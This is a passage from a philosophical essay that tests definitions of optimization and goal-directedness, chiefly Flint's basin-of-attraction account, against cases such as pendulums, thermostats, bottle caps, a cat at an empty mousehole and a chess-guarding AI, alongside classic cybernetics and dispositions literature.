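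*Robust Constraint* doesn't do better with its own proposal. It starts with a set of constraints on a system and considers every state compatible with them. The constraints hold robustly if, after t steps, every one of those states has led to a state whose quality is at least p. In the essay's notation, C is the set of constraints, f(C) the set of compatible states, τ the rule by which states change and Φ the measure of quality, so the condition is

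inf Φ(τᵗ(f(C))) ≥ p

where "inf" picks out the lowest quality in the set, or the limit to which the qualities fall. We can test this on the ball that the essay wants to exclude. Let the constraints be a bowl, a marble somewhere inside it and some friction. Give a state quality 1 if the marble is within a millimetre of the bottom and staying there, and 0 otherwise. After enough time every starting position leads to quality 1, so the bowl robustly constrains the marble. The essay goes on to suggest a two-level model, in which the constraints are themselves under constraints, but breaks off before developing it.

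### A pendulum with a switch

Flint introduced retargetability as a measure of optimizing systems, not as a requirement. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* adopts it along with robustness and studies both in a toy world, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Robustness alone ruled out very little there. Discussion of the essay showed that if an empty board counts as an optimizing system, so does every finite pattern. This raises the question of whether requiring retargetability would exclude the trivial cases.

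It does exclude the plain marble. Flint says that no microscopic change will generally make a ball in a valley roll to a different place. Flint doesn't discuss Bedau's pendulums, but the same reasoning excludes the simple, rubber, balloon and magnetic ones. Warming the rubber band raises the bob's resting point, because stretched rubber contracts when heated, but the whole band has to be heated, which isn't a microscopic change. Moving a magnet isn't a microscopic change either.

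An electromagnet to the left of a steel bob can change where a pendulum comes to rest. If the pendulum is one metre long and the magnet pulls the bob sideways with a tenth of its weight, the bob comes to rest about 10 centimetres to the left of the point directly below its support. With the current off, it comes to rest at that point. In both cases it returns to its resting point after a small push. A single transistor can switch between the two targets, so the pendulum is highly retargetable. With a ring of sixteen magnets, four bits of memory would select one of sixteen resting points. But if adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal, it is hard to see how adding a switch to the magnet would.

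The switch can be treated as part of the system, so that flipping it only moves the pendulum within a larger basin whose target set includes both resting points. The memory cells in Flint's robot can be treated the same way, so if this redescription means the pendulum isn't retargetable, the robot isn't either.

Some clear optimizers pass easily. If the square-root program stores the 2 in (x² − 2)² as a whole number, flipping the last bit turns it into 3. The guess then goes from 1.0 to 1.4, 1.691 and 1.739, and settles near 1.732, the square root of three. Changing one figure on the blueprint makes the building crew put up a different house. The Watt governor and a tree both do worse than the electromagnet pendulum. In the governor's case, someone has to alter its arms or linkage to make the engine run at a different speed.

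Requiring retargetability would also penalise systems that protect their settings. Suppose a robot keeps three copies of its target in memory and follows the majority, restoring any copy that differs. Flipping a bit in one copy no longer changes where the robot takes the vase. With enough copies, no microscopic change would redirect the robot, even though the copies would make it a more robust optimizing system.

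Flint suggests that changes of target may point to a concept like that of an agent, since someone who can find the right small change to a system can make its target match their own goals. Retargetability helps describe how easily people can redirect a system, but requiring it for optimization still admits the pendulum with a switch and may exclude some of the most robust systems.

### Engines that break and engines that recover

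Duality, Flint's measure of how far one can separate an engine of optimization from its object, could also serve as a condition. One reader of Flint's essay at first liked the idea that a system contains an optimizer if it is robust to changes in the object but brittle to changes in the engine. This condition needs a limit on the size of the changes. Without one, the bowl would count as an engine, because the marble returns after a push but not after someone has shattered the bowl. If only microscopic changes count, the condition excludes the bowl and the simpler pendulums. It still includes the electromagnet pendulum, because the bob returns to the left after a push but not after someone has broken one tiny contact in the magnet's circuit.

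The reader gave up the proposal because of a different case, an AI that keeps working when a server goes down, when data on a hard drive are corrupted and even when its own code has minor bugs. Such an AI isn't brittle, but it still seems to be the engine that optimizes the rest of the world. Flint agreed that duality isn't a reliable sign of whether a system contains an AI. Flint explained that most present-day AI systems are dualistic because they rely on computing equipment that the world around them mostly leaves undisturbed. Flint would prefer a system whose core tends to return to a stable configuration after damage. The building crew already has some of this robustness, since a microscopic change to one worker is unlikely to stop the crew from building the house, so a condition that requires brittleness would exclude the crew while still including a pendulum.

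We could drop brittleness and ask only whether there is an identifiable engine. Another reader pointed to a measure from information theory that treats part of a system as an individual to the degree that its present state predicts its future state, after accounting for the information in its environment. The atoms of a robot carrying a vase score well, because their state predicts the robot's next state and the surrounding atoms add little information. An AI that repairs itself could also score well. But the measure identifies parts that carry information forward, whether or not they optimize anything. A stone on the floor under the pendulum could score well too if we don't know beforehand where it lies, because its position now predicts its position later.

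Duality can help identify which optimizing systems contain an optimizer. But requiring it would change the concept of an optimizing system, even if it were a perfect test for engines, because it would exclude Flint's tree, which has no separate engine.

### Learning which world one is in

The reviewer who wanted to distinguish AI from pandemics defined agency as optimization plus learning, so an agent must be able to steer a class of worlds, not just one. The reviewer thinks this idea underlies the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take.

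Another of Flint's readers supplied terms that make the condition easier to state. A task is an environment together with a target configuration set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system with that target set. The object's generality depends on the number and diversity of tasks it solves and on how well it solves them. Flint liked this, and added that the object should solve each task in a reasonably broad range of environments. A bowl solves one task, getting a marble to a certain spot, so the condition has to depend mainly on how broad that range is.

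A pendulum comes to rest below its support on Earth, on the Moon, in a hot room and on a mountain. It steers all of these worlds to the same outcome without any information about which one it is in, and so do the rubber and balloon pendulums. This range of worlds is too easy to exclude them, so the class of worlds has to include some that require different behaviour from others.

A thermostat illustrates this, though the example isn't the reviewer's. Suppose a room is at 18 degrees, the target is 20, and the device sets a switch once an hour. In a cold climate the switch controls a heater, so the room gains a degree each hour the switch is on and loses one each hour it is off. In a hot climate the switch controls an air conditioner, and the effects are reversed. An ordinary thermostat turns the switch on whenever the room is below 20, which takes the room to 19 and then 20 in the cold climate,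 but to 17, 16, 15 and lower still in the hot one.

Now suppose a second device turns the switch on for an hour, checks whether the room has become warmer, and chooses its rule accordingly. In the cold climate it also takes two hours. In the hot climate it takes four, because the room first drops to 17 and then rises through 18 and 19 to 20. The test adds two hours in the hot climate, but the device reaches the target in both climates.

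An ordinary thermostat fails this standard, as do the Watt governor and a torpedo that can't detect that someone has reversed its rudder controls. The building crew passes because the workers will notice if a hoist works backwards. The condition excludes Bedau's pendulums, but also most of the machines that cyberneticians wanted to include. It therefore can't repair a definition of optimization that is supposed to cover thermostats, though this is not an objection to the reviewer, who was defining agency.

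Even a pendulum can be altered to meet a weak version of the learning condition. Suppose its bob is a permanent magnet on a rigid rod, and there is an electromagnet on the left. Someone may have fitted the bob either way round, so the electromagnet may attract or repel it. A relay reverses the current if the bob hasn't settled on the left within a minute. The pendulum now reaches its target whichever way the bob was fitted. It has learned one bit about its surroundings, so the learning condition, like robustness, seems to come in degrees.

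The condition is also hard to state in Flint's terms, because Flint's system includes its surroundings, which makes an unknown world another dimension of the configuration space. A device that reaches the target in every world has a basin that extends across that dimension, but so does an ordinary pendulum when the worlds are the Earth and the Moon. To distinguish learning from not needing to learn, we have to add that the device behaves differently in different worlds, and that the behaviour suited to one would fail in another.

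This is close to Sommerhoff's directive correlation, with the kind of world as the earlier condition. It is the only classic idea in this group that seems to add something to the modern definition. However, it requires dividing the system into device and world, which Flint's definition deliberately avoids. The reviewer recognises this problem. In the theory of embedded agents, which are part of the world they act on, the whole difficulty is arguably how to define learning without assuming an unphysical split between agent and world.

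### The pendulum and the thermostat

Requiring retargetability, a brittle engine or learning does not separate the electromagnet pendulum from an ordinary electronic thermostat. The table applies each condition to the fixed versions of these devices, which have no relay or trial hour.

| System | Microscopic change gives a new target | Separate engine that a microscopic change can disable | Still reaches target if its controls work in reverse |
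|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pendulum | No | No | No |
| Electromagnet pendulum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Electronic thermostat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Watt governor | No | No | No |
| Square-root program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Building crew | Yes | No | Yes |

So no combination of these conditions can keep the thermostat and exclude the pendulum. They differ in that the thermostat measures the temperature and changes what the heater does, while the current in the electromagnet stays the same wherever the bob is. The 1943 notion of feedback captures this difference. Adding feedback to Flint's definition would require looking at how a system reaches its target set as well as whether it does.

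Another reader of Flint's essay recommended going much further and defining optimization by the computation a system performs. The reader's first attempt was that an agent is an optimizer if it plans, using abstraction, toward some goal. This definition excludes pendulums, but it also excludes thermostats, kidneys and the square-root program. The reader noted that it excludes evolution too and would probably need broadening.

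Nagel had considered an older view of this kind, in which the biologist Ernst Mayr explained goal-directed processes in terms of programs. Suppes (2012) reports that Nagel objected that a program can control a process that has no goal, such as the knee-jerk reflex, which isn't persistent. Suppes (1980) agrees with Nagel that people attribute goals to behaviour without being able to examine an internal program. This is less of a problem for the square-root program, because anyone can read its code. But a definition based on planning toward a goal still has to explain what makes something inside a program a goal, which is close to what the system-property theory was trying to explain.

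## A bottle cap that keeps water in

The marble and the pendulums return to a resting point after a push. A bottle cap does not bring anything back, but it keeps in water that might otherwise escape. A definition that only requires a favoured state to last will therefore tend to count the cap as an optimizer.

### Scoring the cap

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), Filan wanted a way to tell from a program's code whether it optimizes, before running it. The worry was that developers might select a neural network for its high reward without noticing that the network itself optimizes for something slightly different. By one natural definition, a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Filan counts Yudkowsky's definition as one of this type. A bottle cap seems to optimize the amount of water in the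 bottle, because without the cap the water would probably evaporate or spill. But Filan considers the cap just a rigid object that some optimizer designed. Filan gives much of the credit for the example to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher.

Suppose a sealed room of 1,024 litres contains an open one-litre bottle and 100 molecules of water vapour. After a while, each molecule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in the bottle at any given moment, so the chance that all 100 are there is 1 in 1,024¹⁰⁰. If someone caps the bottle while they are all inside, and that counts as the best outcome, Yudkowsky's measure gives the cap log₂(1,024¹⁰⁰) = 1,000 bits. The builder who found one of the four best arrangements out of 1,024 scored only 8 bits. Each extra molecule in the bottle adds 10 bits, even though the cap is the same.

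Filan concedes that the cap isn't an optimizer on Yudkowsky's full definition, because describing it as a rigid object of a certain shape is simpler. But Filan is uncomfortable with this answer, because some systems fall short of the optimum in complicated ways that are easy to predict from their source code, and they should presumably still count as optimizers. Filan therefore adds a second example, the liver, which can't be described so simply.

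Another approach is to score changes instead of states. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) subtracts the score of an earlier state from that of a later one, so that "Doing nothing applies no optimization". The capped bottle starts and ends at 1,000 bits, so it scores zero. However, *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, which continues the same work, also compares a system with its default behaviour, and mentions bottle caps as a use for the comparison. Suppose every arrangement with any water outside ranks equally low. Without the cap, the score almost certainly falls from 1,000 to 0, a change of −1,000. The capped bottle's change of 0 is 1,000 bits higher, so this comparison restores the original score.

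A reader of the second draft was puzzled that it discussed the cap, and thought the cap isn't an optimizer because it isn't robust. If its environment changes, it doesn't keep the water in.

### Flint's two reasons

Flint's answer in *The ground of optimization* is similar. The system consists of the bottle, the cap and the water, and the configuration space contains every arrangement of the water molecules, inside or outside the bottle. The arrangements with all the water inside are both the target configuration set and the basin of attraction, so the system doesn't evolve from a larger set toward a smaller one. Flint compares it to a rock on a beach, whose molecules stay bound together without tending toward anything. Flint also points out that a molecule moved out of the bottle has no tendency to go back in, but notes that this restates the point about the two sets, because if stray molecules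 did return, the basin would be larger than the target set.

When the target is keeping water in, the cap now scores zero on the measure log₂(basin ÷ target), however much water there is. But one of Flint's readers pointed out that a bottle cap also maintains its own shape. A plastic cap springs back if someone squeezes it slightly, so the slightly bent shapes belong to a basin around the original one. When the target is that original shape, the cap is an optimizing system of the same trivial kind as the marble.

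*Defining optimization* still lists the cap among its difficult cases, because a very small change, such as adding a cap, can greatly reduce the number of states a system may later occupy, even though nobody has added an optimizer. This is a problem for measures based only on how few future states remain. Flint's definition avoids it because it also depends on whether the system reaches those states from outside them.

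Filan had hoped instead for a solution that refers to a system's internal workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which uses the bottle cap as an example, gives such a definition. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The cap doesn't search, so it isn't an optimizer. But *Selection vs Control* points out that this definition also excludes control processes, and argues that "optimization" shouldn't be restricted so narrowly. Thermostats are the standard example of control, so a definition that excludes them can't repair either family.

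In a later review of the bottle-cap post, Filan reported still knowing of no definition that both avoids the counterexamples and lets people identify an optimizer from its mechanism. Flint's definition doesn't do this either. We can work out from simple physics that water won't climb back into a bottle, but we may have to run a large neural network to find out which states it tends toward.

### A cap that lets water in

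A reader of Flint's essay posted a reply from a colleague, who thought both reasons for excluding the cap came from an arbitrary choice of basin. Suppose the bottle is in a sealed room and its cap lets water molecules in but not out. Water molecules in the room bounce around until they happen to hit the cap and pass through. Eventually all the water is in the bottle.

This isn't an optimizing system if the basin contains only the arrangements with all the water inside, as in Flint's description, but it is one if the basin contains every arrangement in the room. The water behaves the same way in both cases. The colleague suggested requiring every description to have a basin larger than the target set, and then using the system's behaviour to decide whether it qualifies. The one-way cap would then qualify, but an ordinary cap would not.

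We can leave even less to choice if the definition always uses the largest possible basin, which contains every state from which the system ends up in the target set. The configuration space, the target set and the laws of motion determine this basin, so nobody can exclude the one-way cap by drawing a smaller basin. With 100 molecules in the 1,024-litre room, the one-way cap scores 1,000 bits. The ordinary cap still scores zero, because its largest basin is the one Flint gave. So the colleague found a gap in the definition, but Flint was right about the ordinary cap.

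Flint accepts devices like the one-way cap as optimizing systems. In the discussion of the essay, Flint agreed that a container would qualify if it evaporated water poured anywhere into it and condensed the water in a central area.

### A guardian for a chess set

One of Filan's readers imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. If nobody touches the bottle, this cap does what an ordinary one does. The reader thought the difference was that the superintelligent cap would succeed in many more circumstances, including hostile ones.

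Such cases suggest an objection to requiring that the basin be larger than the target set. Suppose a capable AI's only goal is to keep a chess set exactly as it is, and the pieces stay in place. If the description includes only states with the pieces in place, the basin equals the target set, and the AI fails the requirement for the same reason as the bottle cap.

But the configuration space should also include states in which pieces are out of place. The starting position has 32 pieces and 32 empty squares, so there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 ways to have exactly one piece on a wrong square. If the AI would correct every one of these, the basin has at least 1,025 arrangements and the target set has one. The score is then at least 10 bits even if no piece ever moves, so an AI that would put the pieces back meets the definition.

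The objection is more serious if the AI can only prevent damage. Suppose it can catch a ball flying toward the board but can't pick up a fallen piece. Adding the ball to the configuration space isn't enough, because the pieces are still in place while the ball is in the air, so the system is still in the target set. We also have to narrow the target set to states in which the pieces are in place and nothing is heading for them. An approaching ball then takes the system out of the target set, and the AI brings the system back by catching the ball.

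Unfortunately, a glass dome over the board now also passes, since the ball bounces off and the pieces stay in place. The bottle cap passes too if we narrow its target to states in which the water is inside and at rest. A jolt that makes the water splash toward the mouth then takes the system out of the target set, but the cap stops the splash and the water settles again.

The older notion of persistence distinguishes the AI from the dome, but Flint's definition doesn't. Preventing damage can involve compensating changes, just as repairing it can. The AI makes such changes when it moves left for a ball from the left and right for a ball from the right, while the dome does the same thing wherever the ball comes from.

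| System | Flint's definition, target: pieces in place | Flint's definition, target: pieces in place and nothing heading for them | Makes compensating changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass dome | No | Yes | No |
| AI that only catches balls | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI that also puts pieces back | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sommerhoff's directive correlation precisely distinguishes the AI from the dome. The direction of the throw is the earlier condition, the AI's movement is the response, and the ball's path is the state of the surroundings. If the AI moved left when the ball came from the right, it would fail to protect the pieces, so its movement and the ball's path are directively correlated. The dome's position doesn't vary with the throw. The push it gives the ball does vary and could be called its response, but Sommerhoff's definition requires that mismatched pairs be possible, and the dome can't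 push where nothing has hit it. As with the learning condition, adding directive correlation to Flint's definition would mean separating the device from its surroundings.

The notion of constraint in *Robust Constraint* fits the dome and the cap better, because a constraint only has to keep a system in its target region. *Robust Constraint* argues that part of what we want from optimization is a result that lasts, since someone who optimizes a piece of rock doesn't want it to dissolve 100 milliseconds later. That seems right, but the rock also had to get into the desired state first, and the cap did nothing to get the water into the bottle.

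A guardian may also never need to act. If nothing ever threatens the chess set, the pieces would be just as safe without the AI, so the type of definition Filan criticised implies that the AI isn't optimizing. Filan returned to this type of definition in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* and looked for optimizers that it wrongly excludes. Filan modelled these counterexamples on thought experiments meant to show that people can be morally responsible for what they did even if they couldn't have done otherwise.

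We can build a similar case with a second AI that would take over if the first disappeared. Removing the first AI would not change what happens to the pieces, even though it is the only one acting on them. Flint's definition handles both cases, provided the AI would put displaced pieces back, because the definition depends on what would happen from other starting states, not on what would happen without the AI.

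### Where the energy comes from

Rosenblueth and colleagues would have excluded the bottle cap in 1943 because its behaviour is passive, without considering whether it restores anything. The cap supplies no energy of its own, and a molecule that bounces off it leaves with energy that was already in the water. Their definition of behaviour does cover the cap. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that a perfectly static object exhibits "behavior" on their definition if the objects around it are moving, as the water is here. Taylor also noted that they don't define the "correlation" in which a goal consists, and that the word ordinarily means only some mutual relationship, which a cap has with its bottle.

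Braithwaite and Nagel would exclude the cap because it makes no compensating changes. Flint excludes it when the target is keeping water in, because escaped water doesn't return. Requiring a system to restore the target after a disturbance therefore excludes the cap under both the classic and modern accounts, and still includes all four clear optimizers: the torpedo, the regulation of body temperature, the square-root program and the building crew. The requirement has to be about what the system would do if disturbed, since a well-guarded chess set may never need restoring. The classic version is somewhat broader because it also covers an AI that only prevents damage, but neither version excludes the marble.

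A condition modelled on the 1943 division might exclude the marble by requiring the energy for the return to come from a supply other than the disturbance. The marble fails because whoever pushes it up the side of the bowl provides the energy with which it rolls back. The motor-driven rod that copies a pendulum passes because its motor has its own supply. Flint discusses energy for a different reason, which is that any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays. Flint suggests either assuming an external power source or applying the definition only up to some time T, but neither change excludes any of the trivial cases.

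However, the condition also admits some cases of mere equilibrium. Suppose it is 10 degrees outside, and the heater that always gives 1,000 watts is in the house that loses 100 watts per degree of difference from the outside temperature. Someone opens a window, and shuts it when the room has cooled to 15 degrees. The house now loses only 500 watts while the heater still supplies 1,000, so the room warms until it reaches 20 degrees. The energy comes from the heater's own supply, but the heater has not responded to anything.

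The condition also excludes some genuine regulators. On some old windmills, a small side wheel called a fantail keeps the sails facing the wind. When the wind changes direction, it turns the fantail, which turns the sails until they face the wind again. This is feedback in the 1943 sense, but the energy for the correction comes from the same wind that made the correction necessary.

The one-way cap raises a similar difficulty. A cap that concentrated vapour in a bottle without using energy would violate the second law of thermodynamics, so a real one would need something like a powered pump. A bottle full of drying agent needs no pump. The pump would meet the energy condition and the drying agent probably would not, although both gather water from all over the room. Applying the condition would also require a boundary between the device and its surroundings, because Flint's system is closed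 and already contains all its energy.

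## A cat at an empty mousehole

A definition might wrongly include the marble, the pendulums and the bottle cap, but it can also leave too much out. A cat that crouches for an hour at an empty mousehole is hunting, even though it catches nothing. If having a goal means reliably reaching some outcome, it is hard to see how the cat's crouching has a goal.

### From Taylor's rejoinder to Scheffler's cat

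The wording of the 1943 definition makes this case especially awkward. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a correlation "with respect to another object or event", and held that "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time" to direct behaviour toward it. A torpedo is guided by signals from the ship it homes on, but the cat has no mouse to reach a correlation with or receive signals from. If the cat's goal is instead a certain position relative to the hole, then it reached that goal when it sat down, and its waiting has no goal.

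Reading "correlation" more strictly doesn't help. Taylor noted both a loose sense, a mutual relationship, and a stricter one, in which two kinds of thing constantly go together, like the hands of a clock, but the stricter sense also requires two things.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same year. Tugby reports in *Teleology* that they seemed happy to count quite simple things as goal-directed, including a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. The compass, like the torpedo, has something to turn toward. Shielded from all magnetic fields, its needle can come to rest pointing in any direction, whereas the cat keeps hunting even when there is no mouse.

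Tugby traces the objection about missing goals to the rejoinder that Taylor then published. In it, Taylor also explained purpose in terms of belief and desire. These may be tacit; for example, a man whose chair collapses had tacitly believed that it would hold him. People can believe in and desire things that don't exist, so this account can handle empty mouseholes. But it relies on the mental notions that the system-property theory was meant to avoid.

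Scheffler used the cat to object to Braithwaite's theory, which, as Tugby explains, assigns goals on the evidence of past successes. We watch cats catch mice by various routes and despite various disturbances, and conclude that catching mice is the goal of such behaviour. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called theories of this kind "trial and success" theories, and complained that they leave out behaviour directed at goals that nobody ever reaches. Scheffler noted that Braithwaite could stop requiring success, but the cat's crouching at the mousehole would then fit rival goals, such as getting a bowl of cream, equally well.

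### Absent, impossible and unreached goals

Flint's targets are sets of configurations rather than objects, so a system can tend toward something that does not exist yet. For example, there is no house in the chamber when the building crew starts work. In the cat's case, the configurations can cover the cat, the room and the location of a mouse, if there is one. The target set contains the configurations in which the cat has caught the mouse, and the basin contains those in which a mouse is about to come out of the hole. A room without a mouse is outside the basin, but the system would still reach the target if it started inside, just as a marble would roll to the bottom of a bowl if someone dropped it in, even if nobody ever does.

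This removes most of the difficulty about absent objects, but it requires us to include states that this particular system can't get into, because Flint's system is closed and will never contain a mouse if it doesn't contain one already. The definition also classifies the system, not the hour the cat spends crouching. The room is not evolving from its actual state toward a caught mouse, so the definition doesn't describe what the cat is doing now.

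Impossible goals are harder for Flint's definition to handle. Suppose a program tries one fraction after another and stops when it finds one whose square is exactly 2. It tries 7/5, whose square is 1.96, and 17/12, whose square is about 2.007, but it never stops, because no such fraction exists. The target set is empty, and no system can end up in an empty set. Enlarging the configuration space helped with the mouse, but it doesn't help here, because no configuration would count as success. Yet anyone who reads the program can see what it is looking for, so the objection carries over fully to Flint's definition.

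Flint's own example comes close to this. A computer can't store the square root of two exactly, so Flint also accepts the nearest number it can store as the target. That is sensible here, but it means the definition identifies what a system can reach, which may differ from what someone built it to find.

A goal can also be possible but out of reach for the system that pursues it. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that overshoots a light by more and more until it misses. The square-root program does something similar if each move is a fifth of the slope instead of a twentieth. Starting from 1.4, which is almost right, the guess runs

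1.4, 1.445, 1.344, 1.553, 1.042

and then keeps jumping about between roughly −1.8 and 1.8. The 1943 definition can still give the overshooting machine a goal, because the light exists and sends signals, and the definition only requires that we may interpret the behaviour as directed to it. Theories that require a system to achieve its outcome can't do this. Neither can Flint's definition, since even a slight error in the guess leads away from the root.

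This result arguably suits Flint's purposes, since someone who wants to know which systems will bring about a particular state should not expect this program to produce the square root of two. The critics would still consider the result wrong, because the program's goal explains why it computes that slope and not some other quantity.

### Finks, antidotes and mimics

Cyberneticians could also appeal to what the cat would do if a mouse appeared, and Sommerhoff's directive correlation already has this form. Tugby argues that this reply faces a familiar problem about dispositions, which are properties, such as fragility, that a thing can have without ever showing them. Philosophers have found several kinds of counterexample to natural definitions such as "a glass is fragile if it would break when struck". Tugby finds closely similar counterexamples in earlier criticism of the system-property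 theory.

A fink removes a disposition at the moment someone tests for it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a machine that cuts off the power as soon as a conductor touches the wire, so no current would flow if we tested it. Tugby applies the idea to goals with a cat that wants to catch a mouse, but whose owner would produce some salmon whenever a mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse. Nissen had used a similar example in 1981, about a person who wants to unlock a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock.

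We can add a fink to the square-root program by making it store a check number calculated from its guess and halt if the two don't match. The program still reaches the root if left alone, but it halts if someone overwrites the guess. Suppose there are 1,024 possible guesses and 1,024 possible check numbers, and every guess with the right check number leads to the root. The basin then contains 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible pairs, and the target set contains one, so the system scores log₂(1,024 ÷ 1) = 10 bits. A program without the check also scores 10 bits if all 1,024 guesses lead to the root, even though it recovers from every overwritten guess.

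The fink therefore doesn't make Flint's definition give a wrong answer, since the program does reach the root from every matching pair and no others. But the score alone doesn't show how easily a disturbance would stop the program.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to exclude finks by requiring that the thing keep the property responsible for its disposition until the result has had time to follow. Tugby adapts this to the cat, which has to keep certain psychological and physical properties while it goes after the mouse. For the program, we would ask what happens to an overwritten guess if the part that updates it keeps running. This condition is easy to state because the program has a separate part that does the updating. It is much harder to state for Flint's tree, in which no part does the optimizing, so Lewis's repair would again require the division that Flint wanted to avoid.

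An antidote leaves the thing unchanged but blocks the result from outside. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods prevent it by absorbing radiation. Tugby's example for goals is a bird of prey whose victims cast unusual shadows that disorient it. For the square-root program, suppose a second program on the same computer resets the guess to 1.0 after every third value. The guess then cycles through 1.0, 1.2 and 1.334 and never reaches the root.

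Flint's system includes both programs, so its target set is these three values. Its basin is even larger than before, because the reset also brings back guesses that would otherwise have diverged. This correctly describes the whole computer. The antidote is a problem only if we want to say what the first program tends to do on its own, which requires drawing a boundary around that program.

A mimic produces the result of a disposition it doesn't have. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but striking it makes a noise that so annoys someone nearby that he tears it apart. A comparable case for optimization is a program that only stores a number, with an operator who types in 1.41421 whenever the number is different. The stored number returns to the square root of two after every disturbance, but the program does nothing to bring it back. Flint's definition handles this case well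 too, because it applies to the program and the operator together.

Another bird of prey, described by the philosopher Douglas Ehring, is more of a problem. It systematically misses, so it usually wounds its prey instead of killing it, and it behaves just as if wounding were its goal. If we apply Flint's definition to the bird and its prey, the target set consists of states with wounded prey, and including the rest of the field doesn't change this. The same thing happened with the thermostat that was set to 20 degrees but held the room at 26. We can call the wounding a target without contradiction, as long as we don't treat the target as what the bird is trying to do.

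### Benign environments and the size of a basin

A natural response to these cases is that the cat would catch a mouse if nothing got in the way. Woodfield proposed a condition of this kind on Braithwaite's behalf, but it is hard to define what counts as an obstacle. A list of everything that could stop a cat would never end. If an obstacle is instead anything that prevents the outcome, every outcome meets the condition, because any outcome would occur unless something prevented it.

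Tugby makes the same point with Scheffler's other example, a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. Suppose it is freezing outside. If the door opened, the dog might feel the cold and stay in, though its goal had been to get out. We could add that the dog's goal must not change, but that uses the notion of a goal, which we are trying to define. We could require ideal conditions instead, but we have to know the dog's goal to know which conditions are ideal for it.

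The same difficulty came up in the discussion of Flint's essay. A reader found it hard to express in Flint's terms that an AI is trying to do what its user wants, because Flint deliberately left trying out of the definition. Flint suggested that such an AI would achieve the user's goal in a large set of benign environments, but might fail after unlikely mistakes or in unlikely conditions. If "benign" means "such that the AI succeeds", this suggestion is as empty as Woodfield's condition. Flint conceded that the suggestion missed the spirit of the idea, which was to look inside the AI and understand its goals.

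Defining the basin of attraction risks a similar circularity. To deal with the one-way bottle cap, we used the largest possible basin, which contains every state from which the system reaches the target set. By definition, then, the system reaches the target set from its basin. This holds for a torpedo, a marble and a rock that never moves, whose basin for any resting place is that place alone.

However, the size and shape of the basin depend on how the system works, so the definition alone doesn't settle them. The square-root program shows this if we change its step size and count both roots as targets.

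| Move, as a fraction of the slope | Effect of one move on a small error | Starting guesses that lead to a root |
|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | Shrinks to about 20% | Almost all between −3.46 and 3.46 |
| 1/10 | Shrinks to about 60%, on the other side of the root | Almost all between −2.65 and 2.65 |
| 1/5 | Grows to about 220%, on the other side of the root | Only scattered values, such as the roots themselves |

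The exceptions in the first two rows are scattered values such as 0, where the slope is zero. All three programs reach a root from their basins, but this is informative only once we know that two of the basins are wide and the other is just scattered points. Flint's definition therefore avoids Woodfield's problem if we read it as a claim about how large the basin is. It doesn't need to exclude obstacles, because an obstacle makes the basin smaller.

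David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's recent account of dispositions takes a similar approach, and Tugby considers it one of the more promising proposals. It holds that a thing has a disposition if it would produce the result in a suitable proportion of cases. If the owner brings salmon on one in twenty of the occasions when a mouse appears, the cat can still catch the mouse on the other nineteen, so one distracting meal doesn't settle what its goal is. If the owner brings salmon every time, the proportion falls to zero and the fink objection applies again.

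The proportion also depends on how we count the starting points. The numbers between −3.46 and 3.46 make up a vanishing fraction of the number line, but they are about half of the numbers a computer can store in the standard 64-bit format, because those numbers are denser near zero. The program with the shortest moves therefore succeeds from about half of its possible starting points if we count storable numbers, but from almost none if we measure along the number line.

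Tugby also worries about what makes it true that the dog would leave if the door opened. If it's true because the dog has the goal of leaving, then goals explain the hypothetical behaviour, and we can't use that behaviour to define goals. This worry seems weaker against Flint's definition. The program's code and the physics of the computer make it true that a guess of 2.0 would go to 1.2, and we can work out that result without mentioning a goal. A cat's nervous system is far more complicated, but presumably it also determines what the cat would do.

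### Moving right forever

Some systems never reach a target because they have a direction but no destination. The function e^(−x) gets smaller as x grows but never reaches zero. If we apply the square-root program's procedure to it, with moves of a twentieth of the slope, the rule is

new guess = guess + e^(−guess) ÷ 20

Starting from 0, the guess is about 3.9 after a thousand steps and 10.8 after a million. It keeps increasing, more and more slowly, and never settles on a number. The same procedure on (x² − 2)² has a target, although the two programs differ only in the function whose slope they compute.

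The guess eventually enters the set of all numbers above 5 and never leaves it, so that set could be the target. The same is true of the numbers above 10 or above 1,000, so there are endlessly many such targets, each inside the one before, and no number belongs to all of them. On a real computer, the guess would eventually stop moving. In the 64-bit format, a guess that starts at 0 sticks near 31 after hundreds of trillions of steps, because the next move is too small to change the stored number. Flint insists on analysing the physical computer, so strictly speaking this system does have a target set, but that set reflects how the computer rounds numbers, not where the function is smallest.

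One of Flint's readers raised the problem using the example of an agent whose goal is to travel as fast as possible. No set of states can be its target, because it will try to go faster whatever speed it has reached. The reader proposed replacing the target set with a utility function, which gives each state a score, and defining an optimizing system as one that robustly increases the score. Another reader wanted to describe an agent that maximizes the number of dogs without requiring it to reach the greatest possible number. An agent that falls one dog short has missed the target set but has still been optimizing.

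Flint agreed that target sets can't represent a direction without a destination, but wanted a definition that identifies systems that "get back on track" when something pushes them around. Flint worried that an ordering of states leaves it unclear what getting back on track means, which is a separate problem from the risk of including every system.

The e^(−x) program suggests one meaning. Suppose someone moves the guess from 5 back to 2. It takes about 2,800 steps to return to 5, by which time an undisturbed guess would have reached 5.67. The gap has shrunk from 3 to 0.67 and keeps shrinking toward zero. The disturbance fades as it does in the original square-root program, even though neither guess here settles on a final value. If someone pushes the hands of a clock, by contrast, they stay wrong by the same amount.

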